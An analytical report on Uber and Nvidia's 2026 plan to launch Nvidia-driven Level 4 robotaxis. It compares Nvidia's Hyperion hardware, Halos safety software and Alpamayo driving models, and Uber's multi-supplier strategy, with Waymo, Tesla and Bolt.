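# The Uber–Nvidia robotaxi plan against Waymo and Tesla in 2026

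## What Uber and Nvidia announced, and how a robotaxi business is put together

On 16 March 2026 the ride-hailing company Uber and the chipmaker Nvidia announced that they would put a new fleet of robotaxis on Uber's app. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that passengers hail through an app, though the term also covers cars that still carry a person ready to take over. Nvidia will supply the driving software. The companies plan to start in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027 and to reach 28 cities by 2028. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already carries paying riders in both areas in driverless cars, meaning cars with nobody aboard who is responsible for driving. The carmaker Tesla is also pursuing the robotaxi business with its own two-seat car, the Cybercab.

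Each partner published its own account that day. Uber (2026) described a fleet of "entirely NVIDIA software-driven autonomous vehicles" and placed the 28 cities in North America, Europe, Australia and Asia. NVIDIA (2026) included the plan in a longer release about DRIVE Hyperion, its standard design of computers and sensors for carmakers to build into their vehicles. Many of the other robotaxis that Uber offers or plans to offer have an Nvidia computer but run another company's driving software. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Uber's planned robotaxis in Munich would combine Hyperion with driving software from Autobrains. Under the March plan, Nvidia supplies the in-car computer, the sensor design, the driving software and the safety software together, which the industry calls a full stack.

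Neither release names the other 26 cities, the car that will open the service, or the number of cars. The most likely candidate for the car is a Mercedes-Benz. *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, a later Nvidia blog post, lists a robotaxi based on the new S-Class that Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia are developing with Uber. It is the only project in the post that pairs Uber with Nvidia's own Level 4 software, though Nvidia did not tie it to the California launch.

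In the same post, Nvidia gave a looser version of the 28-city target, writing that Uber was scaling its fleet of Hyperion vehicles and planned to reach 28 cities by 2028. This version omits the word "entirely" and is followed by a list of fourteen collaborators, several of which write their own driving software. If a city where Hyperion cars run another company's software counts towards the 28, the target becomes much easier to meet, but also a poor test of whether Nvidia's software can drive a car.

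The plan is not binding, so the first half of 2027 is not a contractual date. Nvidia stated at the end of its March release that nothing in it should count as "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation", and that the timing of its products remained at its sole discretion. The June release includes the same paragraph, so this is standard legal wording and not a sign of special doubt about this project.

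### Three phases and one launch date

Uber and Nvidia set out three phases for each launch city. In the first, a fleet of data-collection vehicles will record local traffic to help train Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of open driving models. This builds on an October 2025 arrangement in which Uber committed to collecting more than three million hours of driving data for robotaxis, with Nvidia providing the processors and the tools to sort it. The second phase is an "operator-led launch". The companies did not define the phrase, but it most naturally means that service starts with a trained safety operator in the car, who watches the system and can take over. The cars will run driverless only in the third phase.

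The companies did not say which phase is due in the first half of 2027. The first phase, data collection, is hard to reconcile with Uber's description of the cars as "entirely" software-driven, although Nvidia wrote only that the "rollout" would begin by then, which could include almost anything. A driverless opening is possible. The operator-led phase seems the best reading, because it is the one the companies themselves call a launch. In that case, they could fully meet their date with a human operator in every car, while Waymo's cars on the same streets have none.

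A robotaxi company can be Uber's partner in a city for months before its service there becomes fully driverless. In Las Vegas, Motional, which Hyundai controls, was already an Uber partner by August 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive. *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reported that the fully driverless service began at the start of December.

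The target for 2028 is clearer about the phase but vaguer about the date. Uber wrote of 28 cities "with driverless operations", so a city where operators still sit in the cars would not count. But "by 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. A launch on the last day of June 2027 would leave six months to reach the target on the first meaning and eighteen on the second. Either way, the companies would have to work on several cities at once, collecting data in some while operators ride along in others. They did not say how long any phase would last, and they gave no test that a city must pass before the operator leaves the car.

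### The older goal of 100,000 vehicles

The fleet of 100,000 cars often attached to this plan comes from a separate announcement on 28 October 2025, five months earlier, though Uber did not mention that number in its own release. Uber and Nvidia had been partners since January of that year, when Uber agreed to share some of its driving data, and in October they expanded the partnership to whole fleets. The firm part was smaller. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, would be among the first carmakers to deliver vehicles, supplying at least 5,000.

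Nvidia gave the larger number, 100,000 vehicles, but set no date for reaching it. In The Robot Report's *NVIDIA partners with Uber to deploy AVs starting in 2027* (2025), Nvidia said it could support Uber in reaching that number over time, with growth starting in 2027. Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025) also describes it as an eventual goal. The news agency AFP, in SpaceDaily's *Uber partners with Nvidia to deploy 100,000 robotaxis* (2025), omitted that qualification and reported an alliance to deploy 100,000 robotaxis starting in 2027. By the following April, the start date had become a deadline in S&P Global's *mapping uber robotaxi technology advancements* (2026), which reported that Uber intended to have 100,000 vehicles "by 2027".

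In Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), a week after the October announcement, the JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked when the 100,000 vehicles would arrive and who would own them. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, gave no date. He spoke of "the initial 5,000 vehicles" from Stellantis and expected that number to grow significantly. Uber said it could pay for cars early on and that outside investors would take over later.

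Even the 5,000 vehicles are unlikely to help with the California launch, because Stellantis was aiming to start production in 2028, after the planned launch date, according to Transport Topics' *Uber to Deploy 100,000 Nvidia-Powered Robotaxis*. Nvidia has also since listed Stellantis in a joint project with Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, so a Stellantis robotaxi on Uber's app won't necessarily use Nvidia's driving software.

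In November 2026, Khosrowshahi expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber's app by the end of the year and more than 2,000 by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Those totals cover every partner, and 2,000 is a fiftieth of the October goal. Since the forecast of 700 is for the end of 2026, "by 2027" must mean some time during 2027. If Uber uses "by 2028" in the same way, its deadline for the 28 cities is the end of 2028.

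A third large number, the 120,000 in the headline of TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026), refers to a wider ambition that includes Uber's other robotaxi partners. Like the earlier 100,000, it is not the fleet size for the March plan. No fleet size for that plan is public.

### What Level 4 means

Both companies describe the cars as "Level 4", a term from a scale of automated driving created by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. The levels differ mainly in what the human still has to do.

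At Level 2, the upper end of driver assistance, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road constantly. If the system misses a stopped lorry, the driver must notice it. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person may look away but must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system needs no human to take over within a defined area and set of conditions, such as certain streets without heavy snow. If something goes wrong, the system must bring the car to a safe state by itself.

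A Level 4 car needs backup components that a Level 2 driver-assistance system can do without, because in a Level 2 car the driver takes over if a camera fails. The current version of Nvidia's Hyperion has two main computers and overlapping sensors, which Nvidia says are meant to keep the car driving safely if one component fails.

Level 4 describes what a system is designed to do, so a Level 4 robotaxi is still Level 4 when it is tested with a safety operator aboard. Uber's headline in March promised "L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis", but every one of them could still have an operator. The label also doesn't measure safety. A Level 4 system can be bad, and a company can declare the level long before it has shown that the system drives well.

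Nvidia constantly describes Hyperion as "Level 4-ready", a phrase that refers to hardware. GamesBeat's *Robotaxis go mainstream* explained that Hyperion gives a carmaker validated computers and sensors on which any compatible driving software can run. A Level 4-ready car may therefore never drive itself, because the hard part, developing good enough software and getting a permit to use it, still has to be done.

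### The four layers of the business

A robotaxi business can be divided into four layers. Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Tesla disagree mostly about how many of those layers one company should control.

The first layer is the driving software, which perceives the road, plans a path and controls the car. In the March plan this is Nvidia's DRIVE AV, which draws on the Alpamayo models. Uber once tried to develop its own, but abandoned the programme after a fatal crash in Arizona and a lawsuit over trade secrets (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*). It still has a smaller role through a new division, Uber AV Labs, which is to develop algorithms for the particular demands of ride-hailing and share them with partners.

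A robotaxi business also needs a car that can carry the extra computers and sensors and be built in numbers and at a price that make sense for a taxi. Nvidia does not build cars, but it offers Hyperion to any carmaker that wants it. Khosrowshahi told analysts he could imagine that in ten years every new car will be capable of Level 4 autonomy and its owner will be able to lend it to a service like Uber's. For now, producing the vehicle takes several companies. In the Stellantis project, Stellantis builds the vehicle, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn helps integrate the hardware, and Nvidia provides the computer.

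Fleet operation includes work that a human taxi driver mostly handles, such as refuelling, cleaning the car and taking it in for repairs. A robotaxi company must hire people and rent space to do this. For the Stellantis cars, Uber took on charging, cleaning, maintenance, customer support and remote assistance, in which staff outside the car help when it is stuck or can't determine how to proceed. Business Travel News Europe's *Uber to launch AV trips in 15 markets in 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Khosrowshahi listed the groundwork as depots, property, charging equipment and talks with regulators. Neither company said in March who would run the Nvidia-driven fleet, but Uber is a reasonable guess based on the October terms.

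The last part is the app, which finds riders, matches each to a car, sets the fare and takes payment. Uber's main asset is its app, which offers human drivers alongside many companies' robotaxis. Waymo offers rides through it in Atlanta and Austin, but has been using its own app as it opens in other American cities. Transport Topics reported in August 2026 that this had led some investors to doubt Uber's future.

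| Layer | Nvidia | Uber | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Its own | Partners supply it | Its own | Its own |
| Vehicle | Designs computers and sensor layout; carmakers build the car | Carmakers and partners supply it | Carmakers build the car; Waymo adds its own system | Builds its own |
| Fleet operation | None | Yes, for the Stellantis cars; varies by partner | Its own, with outside help | Its own |
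| App | None | Its own | Its own; Uber's in Atlanta and Austin | Its own |

Nvidia and Uber supply different layers of the business, which makes them natural partners, but they need a third company to provide the car. Responsibility therefore has to pass between companies. If a car running Nvidia's software stopped at a flooded junction and would not move, Uber would oversee the remote staff who help it, under the October terms. Nvidia would have to work out why its software stopped the car, and the carmaker might have to examine the sensors. Tesla would handle all of this itself. Waymo relies on other companies for the bare car and some of the depot work, but keeps the software in-house.

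The columns in the table also overlap more than they appear to. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone in this business, and Tesla says it trains its driving software on Nvidia computers. Bolt and Lyft, which compete with Uber for riders, are using Hyperion for their own robotaxi plans. Uber is free to put Nvidia's competitors on its app, and one of them, the software developer Nuro, is well ahead in the Bay Area. Moon (2026), in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, reported in November 2026 that Uber and the carmaker Lucid had begun driverless tests in San Francisco with Nuro's software. Those cars have Nvidia processors but are not part of the March plan.

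## Nvidia's case: one driving system for every carmaker

Much of the cost of developing driving software is the same whether one carmaker uses it or twenty do. Nvidia therefore wants to develop one system, sell it to any willing carmaker or ride-hailing company, and improve it with data from all of their cars. The Uber plan will be a demanding test of this strategy, because Nvidia's software has to do all of the driving in cities where Waymo already operates without human drivers.

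### From selling chips to selling the whole system

Nvidia entered the car business as a supplier of parts. In 2015 it introduced DRIVE PX, an in-car computer for processing camera images. Tesla built a version into its cars from 2016 until 2019, when it switched to a computer of its own design. In 2020 Nvidia agreed with Mercedes-Benz to develop the driving software as well as the computer that runs it. The new Mercedes-Benz CLA runs Nvidia's DRIVE AV software, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*, and Mercedes also uses Nvidia computers for training and Nvidia simulation tools for testing. However, the CLA offers only driver assistance.

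A self-driving company can buy Nvidia computers for training its AI, for simulation and for the car itself (NVIDIA, 2026). In his keynote at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang said that Waymo and Wayve used Nvidia computers in both their data centres and their cars, while Tesla used Nvidia processors in its data centres. Huang didn't say which parts Waymo buys, or how many. Waymo has also trained models on chips designed by its sister company Google.

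Huang also said that almost every self-driving company uses Nvidia's technology. It is roughly true that every major commercial robotaxi programme uses Nvidia if buying any of its computers counts, but Waymo and Tesla each write their own driving software. Waymo's record on the road is therefore not evidence that Nvidia's driving software works well.

### Hyperion's sensors and computers

Hyperion is the part of the system that a carmaker builds into the vehicle. Nvidia presented the current version in October 2025 with 14 cameras, nine radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and one lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Cameras can read signs and traffic lights but measure distance only indirectly. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works better in fog, while lidar gives a precise outline of nearby objects. If glare blinds a camera, another sensor may still detect the lorry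 ahead.

The two main computers are both DRIVE AGX Thors. Nvidia rates each at more than 2,000 trillion calculations a second using low-precision numbers, which are good enough for running a trained model.

A standard sensor layout also makes software easier to share. A model trained on cameras in one position may do worse when a carmaker mounts them higher or farther apart, and someone then has to collect new data and retrain it. If twenty carmakers use nearly the same layout, much of that work is unnecessary.

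The published Alpamayo models use only a fraction of this hardware. They take in camera video, and the experiments on the first model used only two forward-facing cameras. Radar and lidar must therefore feed other software in the car. *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Nvidia describes its complete driving software, Alpamayo Stack, as "reasoning AI" combined with classical perception and planning. In classical driving software, separate programs detect objects, predict where they will go and choose a path, and engineers can inspect the data passed between them. A test of an Alpamayo model therefore covers only one component. It could underrate the whole system, since the other parts may catch the model's mistakes, but it can't show whether they do.

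### Halos and the limits on the learned model

Halos is Nvidia's name for its safety software and related testing. In its March release, Nvidia described Halos OS, the in-car portion, as a three-layer architecture on top of its DriveOS operating system. DriveOS is certified to ASIL D, the strictest grade in the car industry's standard for failures in electronics. Above it are a set of safety applications and software that connects the system's components. The applications include an "active safety stack" meant to earn five stars in official new-car safety ratings. Active safety covers functions such as automatic emergency braking.

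Nvidia calls these applications guardrails for the learned model. Huang was more specific at the CES trade show in January 2026, saying that the car runs both the learned model and a classical driving program, which is simpler and easier to verify. A third program, the evaluator, checks whether the learned model can handle the situation safely. If it can't, the classical program drives.

This design is sensible, but it depends heavily on the evaluator. If the evaluator is too cautious, the car will keep falling back on the simpler classical program and lose most of the benefit of the learned one. If it is too permissive, dangerous plans will get through. The situations that a learned model handles badly are also often ones nobody wrote a good rule for, such as a police officer waving cars onto the wrong side of the road. The classical program may be able to do little more than stop there.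 That is usually acceptable in a Mercedes with a person at the wheel, who can drive on. A driverless robotaxi needs remote assistance and may block the road until it comes.

The ASIL D certificate covers how the operating system behaves when something malfunctions. It doesn't show that the car drives safely either, because a car whose electronics all work can still turn in front of a cyclist.

Nvidia is trying to fill that gap with testing. In October 2026 it announced Halos SAFE, a framework that links simulation, bench tests of the software and hardware, road tests and monitoring of cars in service, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026). It is meant to let a developer trace each safety claim to particular scenarios and measurements. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland is one of the assessment partners.

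### From camera video to a planned path

Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models, programs that take in images and text and produce text and movements. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the original design. One of its examples is a junction with stop signs on every side, where two other vehicles have entered before the self-driving car.

The model receives recent camera video and a record of the car's recent motion. Developers can also add a route instruction such as "turn left". The training and test clips gave the model two seconds of history. An encoder cuts each image into small patches and converts them into tokens, the units a language model processes. An image 448 pixels wide and 280 high becomes 160 tokens. The motion record and any route instruction are also converted into tokens, and all the tokens go into one sequence.

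A language model called Cosmos-Reason takes this sequence and generates a short explanation of what the car should do. Nvidia had already trained the model on millions of questions about images and videos of the physical world. At the junction, its explanation was that the car was stopping for the sign, had to yield to a black SUV and a white pickup truck, and would then go straight. Nvidia calls this kind of explanation a "chain of causation" because it is supposed to name a definite driving decision and the visible things that caused it.

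A second and smaller network, the action expert, produces the path. It can draw on everything the language model has computed about the images, the motion and the explanation, which is how the words can influence the driving. It starts from random numbers and refines them, by default in ten steps:

new plan = old plan + step size × estimated direction

To train the network, the researchers mixed the controls a human driver had used with random noise. The network learned to estimate the direction from the noise back to the human's controls. This technique, called flow matching, is useful here mainly because it is much faster than generating the same path one token at a time.

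The finished plan contains 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second over roughly the next six seconds. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the path bends. Simple equations of motion convert these into positions on the road. In each tenth of a second, the car's speed changes by the acceleration times 0.1, and its heading changes by the curvature times the distance it covers. Nvidia's researchers first tried to predict the positions directly, but recorded positions contain sensor noise, and the model learned less well from them. The car begins to follow the plan, and the process repeats with newer images.

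### Does the explanation control the driving?

A written explanation is useful for safety only if it matches what the car does. Much of the work on *Alpamayo-R1* went into making the two match, starting with the training examples.

Driving explanations in earlier collections were often vague ("be cautious") or included events the driver couldn't yet have seen, because the labeller had watched the whole clip. For their own collection, the researchers picked the moment about half a second before the human driver reacted. Annotators listed possible causes from the two seconds before that moment, and only then watched the next six seconds to identify the decision. People labelled or checked about a tenth of the collection's 700,000 clips, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

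After the model had learned to imitate these examples, its explanations still often didn't match the paths it planned. In one case, its explanation correctly had the car stop and then accelerate, but its planned path had the car stop halfway and stay there. The explanation and the path matched in 62% of cases, according to an automatic check.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training shifts it towards those that earn the highest reward. Another AI model graded the explanations from 0 to 5. When the researchers rewarded only good explanations, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the match between explanation and path fell from 62% to 53%, and the path became slightly less accurate. The match rose, to 85%, only when they added a reward for consistency. When they also added a reward for safety, the match was 83%, and the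 rate of close encounters with other road users fell to 3.7%, from 6.9% before reinforcement learning.

Even in the best version trained with the safety reward, about one explanation in six failed the check. Some of these failures may be harmless, since text that couldn't be interpreted also counted as a failure. But Nvidia now presents the traces as material for safety validation under Halos, and an engineer who reads a plausible trace after an incident can't assume that it describes why the car acted as it did. The figures come from a small research model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and later versions may do better.

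### What Nvidia measured in simulation and on the road

To find out whether explanations improve the driving, the researchers trained a comparison model on the same clips to output only paths. They then tested both models in two ways. In the first, each model proposed six paths for a recorded scene, and the researchers measured the average distance between the closest one and the human driver's path. In the second, the models controlled a car in Nvidia's simulator, AlpaSim, through 75 difficult 20-second scenes.

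| Measure | Paths only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human's path, difficult recorded clips | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulated scenes in which the car left the drivable area | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulated scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Average distance driven between such events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |

The improvement was about 12% on recorded clips and nearer 5% on more ordinary ones, which fits the idea that explanations help most in unusual situations. But scoring only the best of six paths makes any model look more accurate than it would be in a real car, which has to choose one. The model's single likeliest path had an average error of around two metres on the general test clips.

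The simulator results support one of Nvidia's two headline claims. The model with explanations left the road less often, and the difference is larger than the margins of error. The claimed 25% reduction in close encounters is a drop from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margins of error. When the researchers counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the distance score barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87.

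The researchers picked the scenes for their difficulty, so the short distance between events, half a kilometre, is a poor guide to normal driving. Other cars and pedestrians in the simulator repeated their recorded movements. This made the test harder in one respect, because nobody braked to let the simulated car in, and easier in another, because nobody reacted badly to it.

*Alpamayo-R1* provides much less evidence from the road. It reports that the model drove a test vehicle through urban traffic "without human intervention", but gives no mileage, number of trips or description of the route, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The test showed that the model can run in a car, but it isn't evidence that the model can carry passengers without a safety operator.

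The model took 99 milliseconds to go from images to a path, just under the 100 milliseconds that the researchers regard as the usual limit, but they measured this on a powerful workstation graphics card, not on Thor. Generating the explanation took 70 of the 99 milliseconds, and a model that output only a path needed 29.

### Getting the model into the car

Nvidia launched Alpamayo, a family of open models, in January 2026 and named Uber, Lucid and the carmaker JLR among the companies that could use it for Level 4 development (NVIDIA, 2026). The first release, Alpamayo 1, had 10 billion parameters. Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March, on the same day as the Uber plan. It accepted route guidance and written prompts, so a developer could replay a difficult scene and see how a different instruction changed the planned path. It could also work with different numbers and arrangements of cameras.

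None of these models was meant to drive a car directly. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page described them as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". In a method called distillation, a developer runs the large model in a data centre, has it label thousands of clips or plan the driving in them, and trains a smaller model for the car to reproduce its answers. Developers have to test each time how much of the large model's ability the smaller one keeps.

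Alpamayo 2 Super, the largest of these teacher models, has 34 billion parameters and takes in video from up to seven cameras covering every side of the car. NVIDIA (2026) announced it in June and opened it to commercial use in August. The model can answer questions about a scene, point to the objects it mentions and label new training data. NVIDIA said on releasing it that the licence lets companies adapt the model and sell the result without asking permission. The same terms now apply to the rest of the model family.

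The larger model is clearly better at answering questions about driving scenes, but its gain in driving is small. In a technical post, NVIDIA compared it with Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, from the previous generation. On difficult recorded clips, the larger model's average error was 0.911 metres, compared with 0.916 for Nano. In 913 simulated scenes, it scored 1.50 to Nano's 1.37, but the margins of error overlap. These scores aren't comparable with those in *Alpamayo-R1*, which came from different scenes.

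Nvidia also wrote that 2 Super ranks first on all the driving benchmarks it evaluated, but its own table contradicts this. On a benchmark for reasoning about driving, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and 2 Super scored 0.433. GPT-5.5 can't steer a car, so it isn't a competing driving system, but its higher score suggests that Nvidia's lead in reasoning is less secure than its marketing implies.

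Alpamayo 2 Edge, which Nvidia announced in October, is the model that matters most for a robotaxi. It has 2 billion parameters and, according to 凤凰网, is designed to produce ten plans a second on Thor. It generates an explanation, which is the slowest step, only when the situation calls for one, so it can skip that step on a quiet street. The *Alpamayo-R1* paper had listed this change as future work.

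Edge also trained in simulation, where its mistakes affected the situations it faced next. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports a 48.9% gain over the best version without that practice. The gain is large, but it was measured in a simulator against Edge's own earlier performance, so a regulator can't tell from it how often the model would crash in Los Angeles.

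An AI-generated summary at the top of the same post gives the time from images to path on Thor as 160 to 190 milliseconds. This is compatible with producing ten plans a second, or one every 100 milliseconds, because a computer can begin processing one set of images before it has finished with the last. Each plan would then be based on images almost two cycles old. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 2.2 to 2.6 metres during that delay. A human driver usually takes longer to react, so the delay doesn't rule the system out, but it is longer than the 100 milliseconds that Nvidia's researchers had treated as the normal limit a year before.

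### What a shared system could gain

The economic part of Nvidia's case is strong. Evertiq's *Volvo Cars expands Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (2026) reports that Volvo, for instance, wants software that can handle motorways, city traffic and parking, and that will later let the driver look away. Volvo would struggle to pay for all of that from its own sales. Nvidia can spread the cost over Volvo, Mercedes-Benz, Uber's partners and others. It can also spread it beyond cars, having extended Alpamayo 2 Edge in December to farm, construction and mining vehicles and several kinds of robot.

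Nvidia could also outlast a small developer if robotaxis take years to become profitable. It sells computers to most of the industry, so it earns money even from companies with better software.

The second half of Nvidia's case is that a shared system learns from every fleet. Any one company's cars rarely encounter a mattress on the motorway or a child in a dinosaur costume, but a system in cars from many makers would encounter them more often. Uber agreed in 2025 to collect more than three million hours of data, over 37 times the 80,000 hours used for *Alpamayo-R1*.

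It is less certain how much this would help. The researchers trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and measured its average error on ordinary driving. Increasing the data from 100,000 clips to 500,000 cut the error from 1.016 metres to 0.880, but quadrupling that to two million clips cut it by less than 1%, to 0.874. They kept the model small and the length of training fixed, and a larger model trained for longer would probably have improved more. The average may also hide progress on rare events. Still, the result suggests that millions more hours of normal traffic are much less useful than a few thousand well-chosen incidents.

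Nvidia may not receive data on those incidents. It promotes its open models partly by saying that companies keep control of their own data. A carmaker can download Alpamayo, train it on private recordings and put the result in its cars without sending anything back. Nvidia would learn from every fleet only if its contracts required carmakers to share data, and a carmaker that sees its driving data as a competitive advantage has a reason to refuse.

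Carmakers that use the same driving system are also exposed to the same faults. If a bad update makes the software misread a certain kind of road marking, the error could affect every make of car at once. Nvidia could also correct it everywhere at once, but regulators might ground several companies' fleets in the meantime.

### Selling to companies it competes with

Nvidia's move into driving software put it in competition with some of its own customers, such as Wayve and Nuro, which both depend on Nvidia computers in cars that will carry Uber's passengers. Such companies might worry that Nvidia's own programmers will learn about the next chip first, that Nvidia will tune the chip for Alpamayo, or that it will one day offer the computer and software together at a price no independent developer can match. Tesla was large enough to leave Nvidia and design its own chip, but a small company can't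 easily do that.

Huang said in the 2025 keynote that customers may take as much or as little of Nvidia's technology as they want, and its partners are using different amounts. Nissan is developing Level 4 cars on Hyperion with Wayve's software. Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division has fitted Hyperion to a version of its ID. Buzz van that is meant to support different companies' driving systems. Volvo is taking the hardware, Halos and Alpamayo Stack together.

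This is a good answer to the charge that Nvidia forces its software on people who only want a computer. It doesn't address the worry about favouritism, which only Nvidia's conduct over several generations of chips could settle. It also weakens the argument for one shared system. When Nissan chooses Wayve, Nvidia sells the computers but gains no customer for its own driving software and, presumably, no data. If most carmakers did the same, Nvidia would have a very good business in standard hardware, but its driving software would be just one of several competing to run on that hardware.

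Uber would suffer more than Nvidia if Nvidia's driving software fell behind. Nvidia could still sell its Thor computer to whoever was ahead, while Uber would have to find another supplier for every city where it had planned to use the software. Uber has protected itself by signing up many other developers.

### Bolt buys the same kind of system

Uber doesn't have exclusive use of the software either. Bolt, which competes with Uber for riders across Europe, agreed in September 2026 to deploy at least 25,000 self-driving cars built by Lucid. According to Browning (2026), in *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe*, Bolt intends to own and operate the cars and wants 100,000 autonomous vehicles from all suppliers on its platform by 2035. The September announcement specified Hyperion hardware but not who would write the driving software. Bolt chose Alpamayo Stack on 21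 October.

Nvidia had called the software in the Uber plan DRIVE AV. It hasn't explained how DRIVE AV relates to the system it sold Bolt, but both are its full Level 4 driving software for Hyperion, with Alpamayo models and Halos. Either way, Uber's agreement didn't stop Nvidia from selling such a system to a direct competitor seven months later. Bolt has also named a minimum fleet size, which Uber and Nvidia have not done for their plan.

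Bolt is further from carrying passengers. It plans to begin collecting data in Madrid in 2027, if regulators approve, and Lambert reported that the cars won't carry riders at first. Germany and France are the next planned markets. Bolt and Nvidia will adapt the software to European roads and intend to put it in other manufacturers' cars after Lucid's. Potter noted in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European projects on Hyperion was a full commercial service in October.

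Lucid is building cars for both Uber and Bolt, with Nuro's software in Uber's cars and Nvidia's in Bolt's. Nvidia says it wants to allow this kind of mixing. It also means Nvidia could use what it learns from Uber's launch in California to improve Bolt's cars in Madrid, unless its contract with Uber forbids it.

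## Uber's case: many robotaxi companies in one app

Uber protects itself against a weak supplier by working with many suppliers. Its strategy, aggregation, is to offer robotaxis from different companies alongside human drivers in one app. By December 2026, Uber had partnerships with at least 30 self-driving companies, according to Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). Ten years earlier, it was trying to develop its own driving system.

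### Uber's former self-driving unit

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the required permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The department ordered it to stop, and Uber withdrew the cars about a week later. It kept testing in Tempe, Arizona, where one of its self-driving Volvos flipped over after a collision in March 2017. A year later another of its cars struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Maxwell recounts that the car's safety operator was watching a television show on her phone.

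The crash is relevant to the Nvidia plan, which will probably also begin with safety operators in the cars. Better software can make operators a weaker safeguard, because they have very little to do when a car drives well for hours and may stop paying attention.

Google had meanwhile sued Uber over trade secrets. The case centred on Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo executive who had joined Uber. He was convicted in 2020, and President Trump pardoned him the following year.

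Uber sold the unit, called the Advanced Technologies Group, to the self-driving company Aurora in 2020, according to Fortune (2025). It then partnered with companies including Waymo, its former opponent in court, and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise has since shut down. Uber would have had to start again if Cruise had been its only partner, which is a good practical argument for having several.

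### The argument for aggregation

Uber (2026) made its case on an earnings call in August, where Khosrowshahi compared driving software with AI models. A few years ago, he said, many people expected AI to converge on a single model, but several companies now have leading models and there are open ones too. He expects the same of self-driving. Ride-hailing companies could then buy good driving software from several sellers. The difficult part would be putting the cars to work in city after city, each with its own regulators and patterns of demand, and Uber wants to be the company that does this for everyone.

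The comparison only partly helps Uber, because companies with leading AI models also sell them directly to the public through their own apps, as Waymo does with its rides.

Uber's argument about human drivers is stronger. Demand for rides changes a lot during the week. Suppose a city needs 1,000 cars on a Friday evening but only 300 at most other times. A company with only robotaxis can buy 1,000 and leave most of them parked most of the week, or buy 300 and make people wait on Fridays. Uber can keep 300 robotaxis busy all week and meet the rest of Friday's demand with human drivers, whose cars it doesn't have to pay for when they aren't needed.

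Uber's finance chief at the time argued at a UBS conference in late 2025 that riders need this mix to avoid long waits, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)* (2025). PYMNTS's *Uber Looks to AI and Autonomous Vehicles to Drive Next-Gen Growth* reports that Khosrowshahi calls it a "hybrid future".

The weakness in Uber's case is that it depends on enough drivers being willing to work mainly at peak times. If robotaxis take most of the steady trips between peaks, driving for Uber will pay less over a week, and some drivers will leave. Uber would then need more robotaxis to meet demand on Friday evenings, and more of them would stand idle on Tuesdays.

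Human drivers also cover places that robotaxis don't. In Las Vegas, Motional's cars serve the Strip, downtown and the Town Square shopping area, but not the airport. A visitor who lands there can use Uber to ride to the hotel with a human driver and perhaps to dinner in a robotaxi. An app that offered only Motional's cars couldn't provide the airport ride, and many visitors would never install it just to get to dinner.

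Uber also says it has enough riders to keep a new company's cars busy from the start. Khosrowshahi told analysts that the number of daily trips per robotaxi on Uber's app is often in the mid-20s to low 30s.

Finally, having several suppliers gives Uber bargaining power. If Motional demanded too much of each fare, Uber could send more Las Vegas trips to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, or to human drivers. This works only where suppliers can replace one another, and Uber had no American city with two driverless partners until 2 December 2026, when Motional removed its safety operators in Las Vegas. Uber had given up this advantage in Austin and Atlanta, where it worked with Waymo, the market leader, by agreeing to offer no other company's robotaxis there.

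Aggregation can also annoy riders who want a particular kind of car. In Las Vegas, someone who requests an ordinary UberX may get a robotaxi at no extra cost and can switch to a human driver. Riders who want a robotaxi can choose a setting that improves their chances of getting one, but Uber doesn't guarantee it.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called this "a little bit of a crapshoot" in a Bloomberg interview quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). The complaint is fair, though she has an interest in criticising a competing app. A rider in San Francisco who prefers a driverless car can open Waymo's app and be sure of getting one. Uber plans to add a dedicated robotaxi option as availability improves, but it will need many more cars to keep waits short for people who choose it.

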